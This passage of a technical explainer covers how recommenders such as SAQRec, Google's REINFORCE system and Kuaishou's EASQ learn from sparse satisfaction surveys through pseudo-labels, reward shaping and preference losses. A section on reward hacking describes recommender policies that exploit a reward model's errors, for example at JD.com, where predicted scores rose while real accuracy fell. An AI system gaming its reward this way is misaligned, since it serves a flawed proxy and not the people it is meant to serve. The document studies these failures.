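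| Clicked video | Similarity to satisfying videos | Weight | Similarity to dissatisfying videos | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 2 | 67% | 0 | 9% |
| Prank | 1 | 24% | 1 | 24% |
| Political argument | 0 | 9% | 2 | 67% |

A small network sets how much each profile depends on the clicked videos and how much on the rated ones. Every clicked video contributes to both profiles, so the separation is only partial. The weights always add up to 100%, so even someone who enjoyed everything they clicked on gets a profile of dissatisfying clicks. If a user has never answered a questionnaire, the attention step has nothing to compare their clicks with.

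The next step uses imputed satisfaction, which is available for every clicked video. The satisfaction model scores the user's clicked videos, and the system sorts them by score and splits them into nine groups of about equal size. It averages the videos within each group, with slightly more weight on higher scores, and learns how much each group should count. Results improved as Zhang and colleagues increased the number of groups from one to nine, and they stopped at nine to limit complexity.

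The weights within a group hardly matter. If a group held only two videos, with scores of 0.95 and 0.85, they would get 52% and 48% of the weight. The groups are also relative to each user, so the top group holds the highest-scoring ninth of a user's clicks even if the model predicts that the user barely tolerated those videos.

### Two outputs and a joint loss

The ranker combines the two profiles, the groups, the summary of all clicks and the user's own embedding into one description of the user. From this it makes two predictions about each candidate video, one for a click and one for satisfaction. Training minimises a joint loss:

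Total loss = click loss + β × satisfaction loss + γ × penalty on large parameters

The click loss compares predictions with real clicks. The satisfaction loss compares the ranker's prediction q with the pseudo-label s:

Satisfaction loss = −[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)]

If the pseudo-label is 0.8, the loss is 0.69 when the ranker predicts 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the ranker predicts 0.8. β controls how much satisfaction counts. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and found that small values made the results worse.

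Imputation turns 62,026 answers into about 6.5 million training targets but adds no new opinions. The pseudo-labels extend the answers about some videos to others with similar embeddings. The real answers affect the ranker only indirectly, through the satisfaction model and the lists of rated videos.

A model can also learn to predict satisfaction without ranking by it. If a user is likely to click on a prank and regret it, an accurate click prediction for that prank is still high. Satisfaction training can change the click prediction only through the parts of the network that both outputs share. For a stronger effect, the platform would have to include the satisfaction output in the ranking score. Zhang and colleagues say the live version combined SAQRec with Kuaishou's existing model, but they don't specify how the two outputs affected the ranking.

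### Mixing the ranker's predictions into the labels

The satisfaction model knows only the embeddings of a user and a video, while the ranker also has the user's history. The ranker may therefore become the more accurate of the two. After a set number of passes through the data, called epochs, SAQRec replaces each pseudo-label with a mixture:

Mixed label = λs + (1 − λ)q

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, used such mixtures for image recognition, because a model that has seen many similar pictures may be right when one picture's label is wrong. But they warned that too much skepticism about labels could produce "a delusional agent".

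Dai, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *LCD*, adapted the idea to music, where a song may play to the end because the listener has stopped paying attention. They set λ separately for each example, giving the original label more weight when the loss was larger. They calculated λ with the cumulative beta distribution. In one setting they tested, λ = 3t² − 2t³, where t is the loss rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within a batch of examples. Zhang and colleagues cite this work and say they calculate λ from the loss with the beta function, but that function needs two inputs, so they probably mean the cumulative distribution too.

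The table applies this formula to a pseudo-label of 0.9, in an invented batch whose losses run from 0.1 to 1.6.

| Ranker's prediction | Loss | λ | Mixed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 1.47 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The ranker's prediction gets the most weight when it is close to the satisfaction model's pseudo-label, and almost none when the two are far apart. The loss measures only how closely the ranker agrees with the satisfaction model, so it is just as low when both make the same wrong prediction. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat a low loss as a sign that the ranker predicts satisfaction well.

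Suppose the ranker's early errors are systematic, for instance because it overrates all pranks. The effect of mixing then depends on a detail that Zhang and colleagues leave out, which is whether a stop-gradient keeps the prediction inside the label fixed during each update. If it does, the force that moves the prediction toward the label is proportional to:

q − mixed label = λ(q − s)

Mixing therefore multiplies the correction by λ. In the first row of the table, where the prediction is 0.1 away from the pseudo-label, the correction would be about a twelfth as large as it would be without mixing. Mixing thus preserves much of the ranker's existing bias.

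Without a stop-gradient, mixing can make errors larger. Reed and colleagues note that their version amounts to rewarding the model for confident predictions. With λ at 0.5, a pseudo-label of 0.6 leads to a prediction of about 0.82, and one of 0.4 leads to about 0.18. If the satisfaction model gives pranks 0.6 when the true value is 0.4, the error grows from 0.2 to about 0.42.

Scattered errors are less of a problem. According to *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026), a model trained on another's predictions can correct some wrong labels by averaging over similar cases, but this fails as the share of wrong labels approaches half. If most pranks are mislabeled in the same way, averaging over them reinforces the error, which *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) calls confirmation bias. A common remedy is to discard low-confidence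 pseudo-labels, but that leaves in the errors the model makes confidently.

Reinforcing a model's own predictions can work when it has better information than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), large language models trained on labels from smaller ones reproduced fewer of the smaller models' mistakes when training also reinforced the large models' own confident predictions. But the large models had already learned a great deal from other data. SAQRec's ranker has the user's history, but much of what else it learns comes from the same clicks that may have shaped the satisfaction model's embeddings, so the two models are likely to share mistakes.

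The best time to start mixing differed between the two recommendation studies. Zhang and colleagues got the best results by starting at the third epoch, and attributed the decline after that to relying too much on imputed satisfaction. Dai and colleagues did best by starting late, after the model had trained well on real plays and skips. Both judged the timing by how well the model predicted behavior, so neither result shows that mixed labels come closer to what users feel.

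A more recent Kuaishou system, described in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026), weights the mixture by each label's estimated uncertainty. For example, an uncertainty of 3 gives the prediction three quarters of the weight. This avoids treating agreement as accuracy if the uncertainty estimates are good.

### What the offline tests found

Zhang and colleagues also tested SAQRec on KuaiRand, a public dataset with 7,270 users and 1.8 million interactions. KuaiRand has no questionnaire answers in the form they needed, so they used 53,343 likes and 10,064 "hate" clicks instead. They argue that likes reveal less than questionnaires because users are influenced by other people's likes. The KuaiRand results therefore show that the design can use scarce positive and negative feedback, but they provide little evidence about how well it works with questionnaire answers.

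The table gives the share of tests in which each model ranked the user's next click above 99 random videos.

| Model | Uses ratings | Main dataset | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | No | 32.1% | 51.7% |
| FMLP-Rec | No | 27.9% | 48.9% |
| FMLP-Rec with ratings added | Yes | 33.7% | 50.7% |
| DMT | Yes | 26.8% | 48.1% |
| SAQRec | Yes | 36.4% | 54.0% |

Adding ratings doesn't always improve predictions. DMT, which processes each type of behavior with its own transformer, did worse than SASRec, which used only clicks. SAQRec's advantage over the best competing model was larger for users with medium to high activity than for the least active users, whose short histories give it less data.

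The researchers then removed one part of SAQRec at a time and repeated the test on the main dataset.

| Part removed | Next click ranked first | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | – |
| Attention that separates the clicks | 34.4% | 2.0 |
| Propensity weights | 35.2% | 1.2 |
| Groups by imputed satisfaction | 35.6% | 0.8 |
| Training on pseudo-labels | 35.7% | 0.7 |

With one test click for each of 9,756 users, a loss of 0.7 points amounts to about 70 users. The last two rows differ by about three users, too few to show which part matters more. The attention step, which uses real answers, contributed the most, and the pseudo-labels contributed the least. However, the test measures clicks, so it could understate how much the pseudo-labels matter for satisfaction.

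Li and colleagues tested SAQRec more directly by scoring it on pairs of videos with different questionnaire answers. They rebuilt it on a newer Kuaishou ranker and compared it with the same ranker trained directly on the answers. In one part of the app, SAQRec put a preferred video first in 48.1% of tests, against 47.0% for direct training. In another, the figures were 46.9% and 43.8%, but all the hit rates reported there for these two models are multiples of 1/32. The test may therefore have had only 32 cases, in which case SAQRec led by one. EASQ put a preferred video first more often than either model in both parts of the app.

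### The seven-day live test

Zhang and colleagues tested SAQRec on 10% of Kuaishou's main traffic for seven days, with the platform's existing model as the control.

| Measure | Average change | Smallest daily change | Largest daily change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user watch time | +0.124% | +0.085% | +0.164% |
| Average video watch time | +0.509% | +0.328% | +0.594% |
| Ratio of positive to negative feedback | +0.333% | +0.238% | +0.405% |

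For someone who watches for an hour a day, a 0.124% rise is about 4.5 seconds. Kuaishou regards a 0.1% rise in watch time as significant because of the platform's scale. The paper gives no margins of error, but all three measures rose every day, so chance is a less likely explanation. If "average video watch time" means the time spent on each viewing, people watched about 0.4% fewer videos and watched each one for longer.

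The positive feedback consisted of actions such as sharing, liking and commenting. Zhang and colleagues don't report questionnaire answers from the live test, so the test gives no direct evidence that users were more satisfied.

### Distilling satisfaction into retrieval

Pseudo-labels can also affect which videos reach the ranker. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's predictions, often because the student needs less compute. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes distillation as a standard way to align retrieval models with the goals of later ranking stages. Meta uses it to train some of the Reels retrieval models on UTIS predictions, which may help them find niche videos that would otherwise never reach the ranker.

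The student can learn more from scores than from yes-or-no labels. Scores of 0.95 and 0.55 might both become "yes", although the satisfaction model predicts a much better experience for the first video. Meta's labels come from the final ranking stage, but retrieval has to search the whole catalogue, including kinds of video that seldom reach that stage. *Gryphon-v2* reduces this mismatch in its own system by having the teacher score candidates that the current student proposes, as well as items from past recommendations.

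In *Bridging the Gap*, Khani, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that student models in Google's video ranking systems also learned their teachers' biases. In one test, the models predicted the long-term value a user would bring to the platform, which is noisy and which even large models estimate with a bias. A student trained on real outcomes and the teacher's predictions through the same output had an error of 12.20, almost the same as the 12.21 of a model with no teacher. Using a separate output for each reduced the error to 12.15.

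SAQRec's separate click output gives it similar protection, because a wrong pseudo-label can't directly change the click target. The satisfaction output lacks this protection because all its targets come from the satisfaction model or the ranker itself.

Khani and colleagues also tested which predictions to distill. Distilling only the main engagement predictions raised engagement by 0.75% and satisfaction by 0.39%. Adding the main satisfaction predictions increased the engagement gain to 1.13% but left the satisfaction gain at 0.39%. Khani and colleagues recommend distilling both.

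### What the ranker gains and inherits

Unlike adding a satisfaction term at the end of ranking, training on pseudo-labels can change the ranker's internal layers so that they keep information about satisfaction that click training would discard. But to undo the change, engineers have to retrain the ranker or restore an older version.

Errors in both the answers and the satisfaction model carry over to the ranker. *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) points out that methods for selecting good pseudo-labels usually treat the original labels as perfect, so mistakes in those labels spread to the pseudo-labels. On a video platform, one careless tap can affect the pseudo-labels of many similar videos. The ranker also learns any response bias that the propensity weights fail to remove.

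Shao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, avoid inheriting these errors by training a Kuaishou ranker without survey answers. It learns from pairs of videos, giving more weight to pairs that signals such as predicted watch time and likes rank differently. The researchers use questionnaires only to check the result, and report that the new ranking agrees with the answers better than previous rankings did. This is a more independent check than testing a model on the kind of answers it learned from. But disagreement between engagement signals only shows that the right order is uncertain, and the training labels still come from those signals. If people watch a video to the end, like it and later regret it, the signals agree, so the method gives that video no extra weight.

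## Rewarding predicted satisfaction in reinforcement learning

A ranker trained on pseudo-labels learns to predict satisfaction, which doesn't guarantee that it will recommend satisfying videos. Reinforcement learning trains a recommender on its own choices. The recommender suggests an item, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. If the reward includes imputed satisfaction, the recommender learns to choose items that the satisfaction model rates highly.

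Christakopoulou and colleagues built a recommender of this kind at Google and published the work at the ECML PKDD conference in 2025. The system is older than that, since the same live results appear in Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, a workshop paper posted online in September 2022.

### Recommendation as a series of choices

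In reinforcement learning, the state is the system's information about the user's interests and situation, and an action is recommending an item. The user's response produces a reward, such as minutes watched, and changes the state before the next recommendation. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of recommending item a in state s. The policy is trained to maximize the total reward over the whole series of recommendations.

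Each recommendation therefore gets credit for what follows it as well as for its own reward:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the reward is minutes watched, and someone watches a two-minute introduction to chess followed by two ten-minute chess videos. The introduction's return is 2 + 9 + 8.1 = 19.1, compared with 6 for a six-minute video after which the user leaves. A two-minute video with a cliffhanger that led to the same later viewing would have the same return as the introduction.

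Google uses REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that changes the policy after each recommendation as follows:

Change in the policy ∝ Rₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The second factor is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make the chosen item more likely. The return sets the size of the step, so a return of zero leaves the parameters unchanged. In the simplest policy, each item has a score, and a higher score gives it a higher probability. If an item with a probability of 0.2 earns a return of 6, its score rises in proportion to 6 × (1 − 0.2) = 4.8, and the other items' scores fall by the same amount in total.

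### Learning from other recommenders' choices

This update is correct only if the policy being trained made the recommendations itself, but large platforms learn mostly from records of what older or parallel recommenders chose. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) simulated this problem in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, the YouTube work on which Google's satisfaction system builds. They used ten items worth 1 to 10 points, and the old recommender chose the worst item ten times as often as the best.

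Without a correction, the new policy ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old recommender chose it. The best item gets a probability of 4.5%, the same as the worst, and the two middle items get the most, at 13.6% each. The off-policy correction multiplies each update by a ratio:

Change in the policy ∝ [π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ)] × Rₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here β is the probability that the old recommenders would make the same choice. If the new policy would recommend an item 10% of the time and the old ones did so 2% of the time, the record counts five times. Weighting survey answers by their propensity follows the same reasoning. With this correction, the simulated policy learned to choose the best item.

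A full correction would also include the ratios for all later recommendations, because the old recommenders chose those too. But twenty ratios of 2 multiply to more than a million, so one session could dominate training. Chen and colleagues at YouTube keep only the first ratio and can cap it, which introduces some bias but makes the updates much steadier. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, keep several ratios. In offline estimates on music-streaming data, this gave a higher reward per session than keeping one, but they did not test the policy on live listeners.

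YouTube's system also has to estimate β, because many of its recommenders don't record the probabilities of their choices. A second output of the network learns to predict those choices.

Another adjustment accounts for recommending several items at once. The standard correction leads to a policy that puts nearly all its probability on the single best item, but a candidate generator has to supply many. For K items, the top-K correction multiplies each update by:

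K × (1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

With K at 10, the multiplier is about 9.1 for an item with a probability of 1% and 0.02 for one with a probability of 50%. Training therefore promotes a good item strongly until it is likely to be among those selected, then lets other items gain probability. In a simulation with two places to fill and items worth 10, 9 and 1, the standard correction settled on the first item, while the top-K version split most of the probability between the first two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimates from the published chart that they received roughly 60% and 40%. The top-K correction assumes that the user interacts with at most one of the items shown.

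### Two heads on one network

Google's network summarizes the user's history and combines it with context such as the time of day and device type. The result, called the user state, goes to two output sections, or heads. The policy head gives the probability of recommending each item. The satisfaction head combines the user state with the item's embedding and predicts the probability that this user would give the item four or five stars. Based on user studies, Christakopoulou and colleagues treat one, two and three stars as unsatisfying.

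The heads share most of the network so that, as in YouTube's 2019 ranker, plentiful engagement data can help predict scarce survey answers. A stop-gradient keeps the satisfaction head's training from changing the shared layers, which the policy also depends on, so a small number of ratings can't distort them. SAQRec freezes its embeddings for a similar reason, but Google's keep changing as the policy trains. Survey answers therefore affect the shared layers only through the policy's reward, which includes imputed satisfaction.

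Most of the ratings are high, so a model could be right most of the time by predicting that everything is satisfying. The researchers gave low ratings extra weight in training, and weights of 3 or 5 produced the highest AUC on held-out ratings. Larger weights could make the satisfaction head less accurate and hurt the policy head, presumably through the reward, since the stop-gradient prevents the satisfaction head's training from directly affecting the policy head.

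Extra weight on low ratings also lowers every predicted probability. With a weight of 5, an item that satisfies 80% of raters would get a prediction of 0.8 / (0.8 + 5 × 0.2) = 44%. The researchers therefore calibrate the predictions afterwards to match the real mix of high and low ratings. Without calibration, an item would have to satisfy about 94% of raters to pass the cut-off of 0.75 that they use in the reward. Even calibrated predictions describe only the people who answer surveys. If satisfied viewers were 3.5 times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, an item at the cut-off would satisfy only 46% of all its viewers.

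The satisfaction head scores past viewings, so it can use the time the user spent watching, which isn't available to a satisfaction term in a value formula because that term has to score a video before the user sees it. Time spent alone predicted ratings less well than the item's identity. Adding the creator to the item's identity helped slightly, and adding time spent as well helped considerably. The user state alone did as well as those three features together, and combining everything worked best. Much of what the head can predict therefore depends on who is rating and when, rather than on the item.

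The two heads train at the same time, but the policy starts with a reward based on engagement alone. The reward includes imputed satisfaction only once the satisfaction head is properly trained. If an untrained head gave every item a probability near 0.5, all the items would fall below the cut-off and the policy would have no rewards to learn from.

### Engagement multiplied by satisfaction

The reward for a recommendation is:

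Reward = engagement reward × satisfaction reward

The engagement reward is based on what the user did, and the satisfaction reward on the satisfaction head's prediction. The simplest satisfaction reward is the predicted probability of satisfaction. In live tests, this reward reduced unsatisfying engagement but produced no statistically significant rise in satisfied engagement. The invented examples below show a possible reason.

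| Video | Minutes watched | Predicted satisfaction | Plain multiplication | Satisfaction squared | Cut-off at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank compilation | 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Cooking lesson | 6 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Travel film | 30 | 0.76 | 22.8 | 17.3 | 22.8 |

If the reward is simply watch time multiplied by predicted satisfaction, ten minutes of pranks gets a higher reward than six minutes of a much more satisfying cooking lesson. Most of Google's recommendations had a predicted satisfaction above 0.5. Predicted satisfaction can differ between two such items by a factor of two at most, while their watch times can easily differ by a factor of ten.

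Squaring the probability puts the lesson ahead of the pranks. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that raising the probability to a power above 1 gave slightly better results than multiplying the reward by the probability itself. A cut-off worked best. If the predicted probability is above 0.75, the system multiplies the reward by it, and otherwise it sets the reward to zero, so the pranks earn nothing. With the cut-off in place, raising the probability to a power brought no significant improvement.

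The cut-off is abrupt. The travel film would earn nothing at 0.74, but at 0.76 it earns four times as much as the lesson. Above the cut-off, watch time still decides most comparisons, so the system favors the longest viewing among items that are satisfying enough. A zero reward leaves an item's score unchanged, so the item becomes less likely to be recommended only as other items' scores rise.

The published formula is ambiguous about whether the engagement reward covers one item or the discounted total of everything that followed. If it is the total, a low satisfaction prediction for one video also cancels the credit for all later viewing.

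The cut-off may also favor some users over others. Since the user state predicts ratings so well, some people probably have predictions below 0.75 for almost everything they watch. The policy would learn almost nothing from their viewing and mainly learn what pleases people who are easily satisfied. A cut-off relative to each user's average would avoid this, but the researchers tuned a single cut-off to the overall distribution of answers and don't report results for different kinds of users.

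### The month-long live test

The A/B test ran for more than a month on a fixed, randomly chosen set of users. Each group had a REINFORCE candidate generator that kept training on interactions less than a day old. The control group's generator used a reward based on engagement alone.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
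| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

These effects are small partly because the change was to one of several candidate generators. A ranker, which the researchers don't report changing, still decided which items users saw and in what order.

The first two rows combine real engagement with satisfaction predictions from another model, whose features and architecture differ from the satisfaction head's. Both changes are statistically significant. Using a second model is better than evaluating the satisfaction head with its own predictions, but both models predict survey answers and may have the same biases. The survey answers in the next two rows are more direct evidence, though the paper doesn't give margins of error for them.

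The last three rows are the most persuasive because the satisfaction head didn't use likes, dislikes or dismissals as inputs or targets. Dismissals, which users make on their own initiative, fell by 3%. The improvements are largest for bad experiences, as in Meta's test of Retentive Relevance. The paper doesn't report total engagement. If the satisfied and unsatisfying categories cover all engagement, the total rose only if satisfied engagement made up more than about 80% of it.

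Training the satisfaction head to predict whether an answer would be satisfying worked better in live tests than training it to predict the number of stars. The researchers suspect this is because the model behind the satisfied-engagement measure was trained in a similar way. If so, part of the gain came from matching the measure more closely, which is also a reason for some caution about the first two rows.

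### Learning the reward model's mistakes

A policy trained on predicted satisfaction can learn to recommend items that the satisfaction model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimization that leads to high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility. A policy can do this just by searching a large catalogue for items with high predicted satisfaction.

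Suppose a satisfaction model scores 9,900 of 10,000 videos correctly, including 100 that should score above 0.9. It gives the remaining 100 a score of 0.95 because they resemble popular tutorials, when they should score 0.5. The model is 99% accurate overall, but it is wrong about half of the videos it scores above 0.9, and a policy that looks for the highest scores will choose from those videos first.

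Google's design limits this in two ways. It multiplies the prediction by real engagement, so a video that nobody watches gets no reward, however high its predicted satisfaction. It also keeps surveying users about what they have recently watched. If the policy starts recommending an overrated kind of video, some viewers will say they were disappointed, and the satisfaction head can learn from their answers. With a 2% response rate, this could take a long time for rare kinds of video. Continued surveying also won't correct errors caused by who chooses to answer.

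Newer recommenders can be more exposed to errors in the reward model. Many generate a code that identifies an item, much as a language model generates words, and the reward model then scores candidates that the user may never have seen. Matveev and colleagues argue that deployed systems of this kind, such as Kuaishou's OneRec, learn to recommend what the reward model scores highly instead of maximising long-term reward.

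*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem at the Chinese retailer JD.com, where the reward was a click prediction from the company's ranker. After the recommender was trained on this reward alone, the reward model's average score for the top ten items rose from 0.198 to 0.216. But the share of tests in which the user's real next item appeared in the top ten fell from 11.01% to 10.39%, and the rate of invalid output rose from 0.08% to 0.89%.

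The ranker had learned from items that customers had been shown, so its scores were less reliable for items they hadn't been shown. When the researchers sorted 50 candidates by reward instead of by the policy's own probabilities, the real next item moved up by only half a place on average. With 128 candidates, it moved down slightly. Sorting by reward helped much more when the policy did badly. If the policy had put the real item outside the top third of 50 candidates, sorting by reward moved it up by 11 places.

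Xu and colleagues therefore train on real next items throughout and add the reward only when the policy ranks the real item outside its top third and the reward model ranks it in the top third. The reward model must also rank items generated for other users in the bottom tenth. This raised the share of tests with the real item in the top ten to 11.63% by the end of training, with a peak of 12.18%. In an eight-day live test, the new version significantly increased page views, click rates and time spent.

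This method would be hard to use for satisfaction. It relies on the reward model only where the model agrees with what the customer did next, but a platform adds satisfaction to the reward to discourage some of the things people click on. A platform could instead check the reward model against survey answers, but very few viewings have them.

### Favorites across all users

A reward model can also make recommendations more alike even when its own rankings are varied. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained language models to recommend Amazon products, using a conventional recommender's scores as the reward. In one test on beauty products, the number of items that the model ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. The share of users whose next purchase appeared in the top ten hardly changed, from 8.5% to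 8.4%, so an accuracy measure alone would not have revealed the loss of variety. Across four settings, the number of different first-ranked items fell by 36% to 80%.

The researchers split each score into the item's average across users and the current user's deviation from that average. When trained on the averages alone, the recommender ranked only 32 different items first across 15,750 users. Training on the deviations alone raised the number to 1,830, although the hit rate fell slightly to 8.1%. Random rewards had almost no effect, so the loss of variety came from the scores, not from reinforcement learning in general.

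A satisfaction model will also give some videos high predictions for nearly everyone. Subtracting each video's average prediction would stop the policy from showing these videos to everybody. But a video may have a high average because it is better made or more useful than others, and subtracting the average would remove that information from the reward. The Amazon tests measured variety and the prediction of purchases, so they don't show how much of the average a platform should keep when the reward is satisfaction.

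### Caution and simpler rewards

Another remedy is to trust uncertain predictions less. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which concerns language models, calls this pessimism. A platform could, for example, subtract one standard error from each prediction. A video with a predicted satisfaction of 0.90 and a standard error of 0.20 would then score 0.70, lower than a video with a prediction of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.02, which would score 0.78. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) builds uncertainty estimates into a recommender's rewards.

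Pessimism penalizes new and niche videos, even good ones, because they have few ratings. It also fails when the model is confidently wrong, which may happen if dissatisfied viewers seldom answer surveys.

Some platforms choose a reward they can estimate more reliably. In *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026), Kuaishou used predicted clicks to guide its live-stream recommendations because clicks are more plentiful and stable than follows or gifts. For video search, *SaFRO* (2026) describes a model that predicts satisfaction from behavior. A search earns no satisfaction reward if the user rewrites the query, on the assumption that the results failed. But someone who found a good pasta recipe and then searched for a sauce to go with it might also count as dissatisfied.

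Kuaishou has tested rewards that don't come from a reward model. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, describe the company's earlier reward model as "susceptible to reward hacking". Their alternative compares how long a user watched a video with how long the same user watched others of similar length. Viewings in the top quarter get a reward of +1, those where the user taps "dislike" get −1, and all others get zero.

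In live tests of the new recommender on Kuaishou's main app, time in the app rose by 0.299% with direct feedback and 0.269% with the reward model, compared with the previous version of OneRec. Comments rose by 0.9% with direct feedback and 15.5% with the reward model. The report attributes the contrast to direct feedback consisting mainly of watch time, while the reward model combined several objectives. The tests didn't include survey answers, so they can't show which version satisfied users more.

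Direct feedback removes the errors of a learned reward, but it also removes imputed satisfaction and leaves watch time as the main goal. It didn't prevent other side effects, such as a 44.7% fall in views of newly uploaded videos with little viewing history on Kuaishou's main app when the company used the new recommender for all of a test group's requests.

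## Aligning a ranker with survey answers during online training

Replacing a reward model with watch time avoids the model's errors but leaves the survey answers unused. EASQ, a Kuaishou system from January 2026, trains the ranker directly on the answers as they arrive, alongside the usual data on clicks and watch time.

Kuaishou's ranker trains online, so it keeps learning from new viewings while it serves users. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes EMER, the Kuaishou ranker whose training method EASQ follows. EMER processes more than ten billion requests a day, each with about 500 candidate videos. A single request can supply up to 124,750 pairs of videos to compare on predicted watch time alone. Survey answers follow fewer than one view in 10,000, so they would have almost no effect if they had the same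 weight as viewings and trained the same parameters. If the platform multiplied the weight of each answer by 10,000 to compensate, one careless tap could move the whole network as far as 10,000 viewings.

Li and colleagues object that satisfaction models trained offline go stale. This objection applies better to SAQRec than to Google's system, whose satisfaction head was trained at the same time as the policy. Li and colleagues didn't measure how quickly satisfaction predictions go out of date, for instance by comparing a fresh model with a month-old one.

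EMER itself learns only from behavior. Among the videos someone watched in the same request, it learns to rank those that drew several positive actions above those that drew one, and those that drew one above those that drew none. For all 500 candidates, including those nobody saw, it also learns the rankings implied by an earlier model's predictions of watch time, likes and other actions. In live tests in two parts of the app, EMER increased time in the app by 1.39% and 1.20% compared with Kuaishou's hand-designed formula. He and colleagues call what it learns "relative advantage satisfaction", although users never tell the system whether they were satisfied.

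### A separate path for survey answers

EASQ gives survey answers parameters of their own. The ranker's lower layers multiply a list of input features x by a large table of weights, W, to produce a representation h. EASQ adds a second, much smaller set of weights with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA:

h = Wx

Δh = BAx

A and B are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would hold a million numbers, while A and B with a rank of 8 would hold 16,000 in total. When there are only a few survey answers, training 16,000 numbers can be more reliable than training a million.

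Two stop-gradients then decide which data can change which weights:

Main input = h + stop-gradient(Δh)

Satisfaction input = stop-gradient(h) + Δh

Both inputs contain the same numbers, because a stop-gradient doesn't change the forward pass. They differ only in training, where the behavior loss can adjust W but not A and B, and the satisfaction loss can adjust A and B but not W.

Each input goes to its own group of expert networks. One group produces the main score y, which orders the feed, and the other produces a satisfaction score s, which EASQ uses only in training. A router sets each expert's weight. Many such systems activate a fixed number of experts, but EASQ's router can set any weight to zero, so the number varies between videos. Li and colleagues found that the satisfaction task worked best with fewer experts than the main task, probably because there are too few survey answers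 to train many experts.

Both groups learn from pairs. If video i should rank above video j, the losses are:

Behavior loss = −log σ(yᵢ − yⱼ)

Satisfaction loss = −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If a satisfying video scores 1.5 and a dissatisfying one 1.0, the loss is 0.47. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 0.97. The order within each pair comes from behavior in the first loss and from survey answers in the second.

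A third loss, adapted from language models, trains the main score on the survey pairs. The table shows which parameters each loss can change.

| Loss | Main weights W | Main experts | LoRA weights A and B | Satisfaction experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Satisfaction | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preference | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The separation is therefore one-way, because behavior never trains the LoRA weights but survey answers train the main weights through the preference loss.

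Without that third loss, training on behavior could cancel the effect of the survey answers. The main input equals (W + BA)x, and the behavior loss can change W freely. Suppose that W is a single weight of 2.0, which is ideal for predicting behavior, and that training on the survey answers adds 0.3 through BA. Training on behavior can then lower W to 1.7, which returns the main input to 2.0x.

Li and colleagues don't explain how they form the survey pairs. Even heavy users rarely answer surveys, so hardly anyone will have rated one video satisfying and another dissatisfying within a single request. Most pairs probably combine answers from different requests or different people, or compare a rated video with unrated ones. Pairs that combine different people's answers could teach the model which users rate generously instead of which videos are better.

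### How direct preference optimization works

The third loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for language models. Engineers had been training a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then using reinforcement learning to find replies with high rewards. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they penalized it for moving away from a reference, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training:

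Objective = average reward − β × distance from the reference

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

π(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward for option x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference gives two options equal chances and the reward of one is higher by β, the best policy chooses the higher-reward option 2.7 times as often as the other, or 73% of the time.

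The equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x) = β log[π(x)/π_ref(x)] + β log Z

So any policy implies a reward, which depends on how far the policy has raised or lowered each option's probability relative to the reference. DPO assumes that people prefer x⁺ to x⁻ with probability σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)). In that difference Z cancels, which is fortunate because computing it would mean adding up every possible reply. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

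Loss = −log σ(β log[π(x⁺)/π_ref(x⁺)] − β log[π(x⁻)/π_ref(x⁻)])

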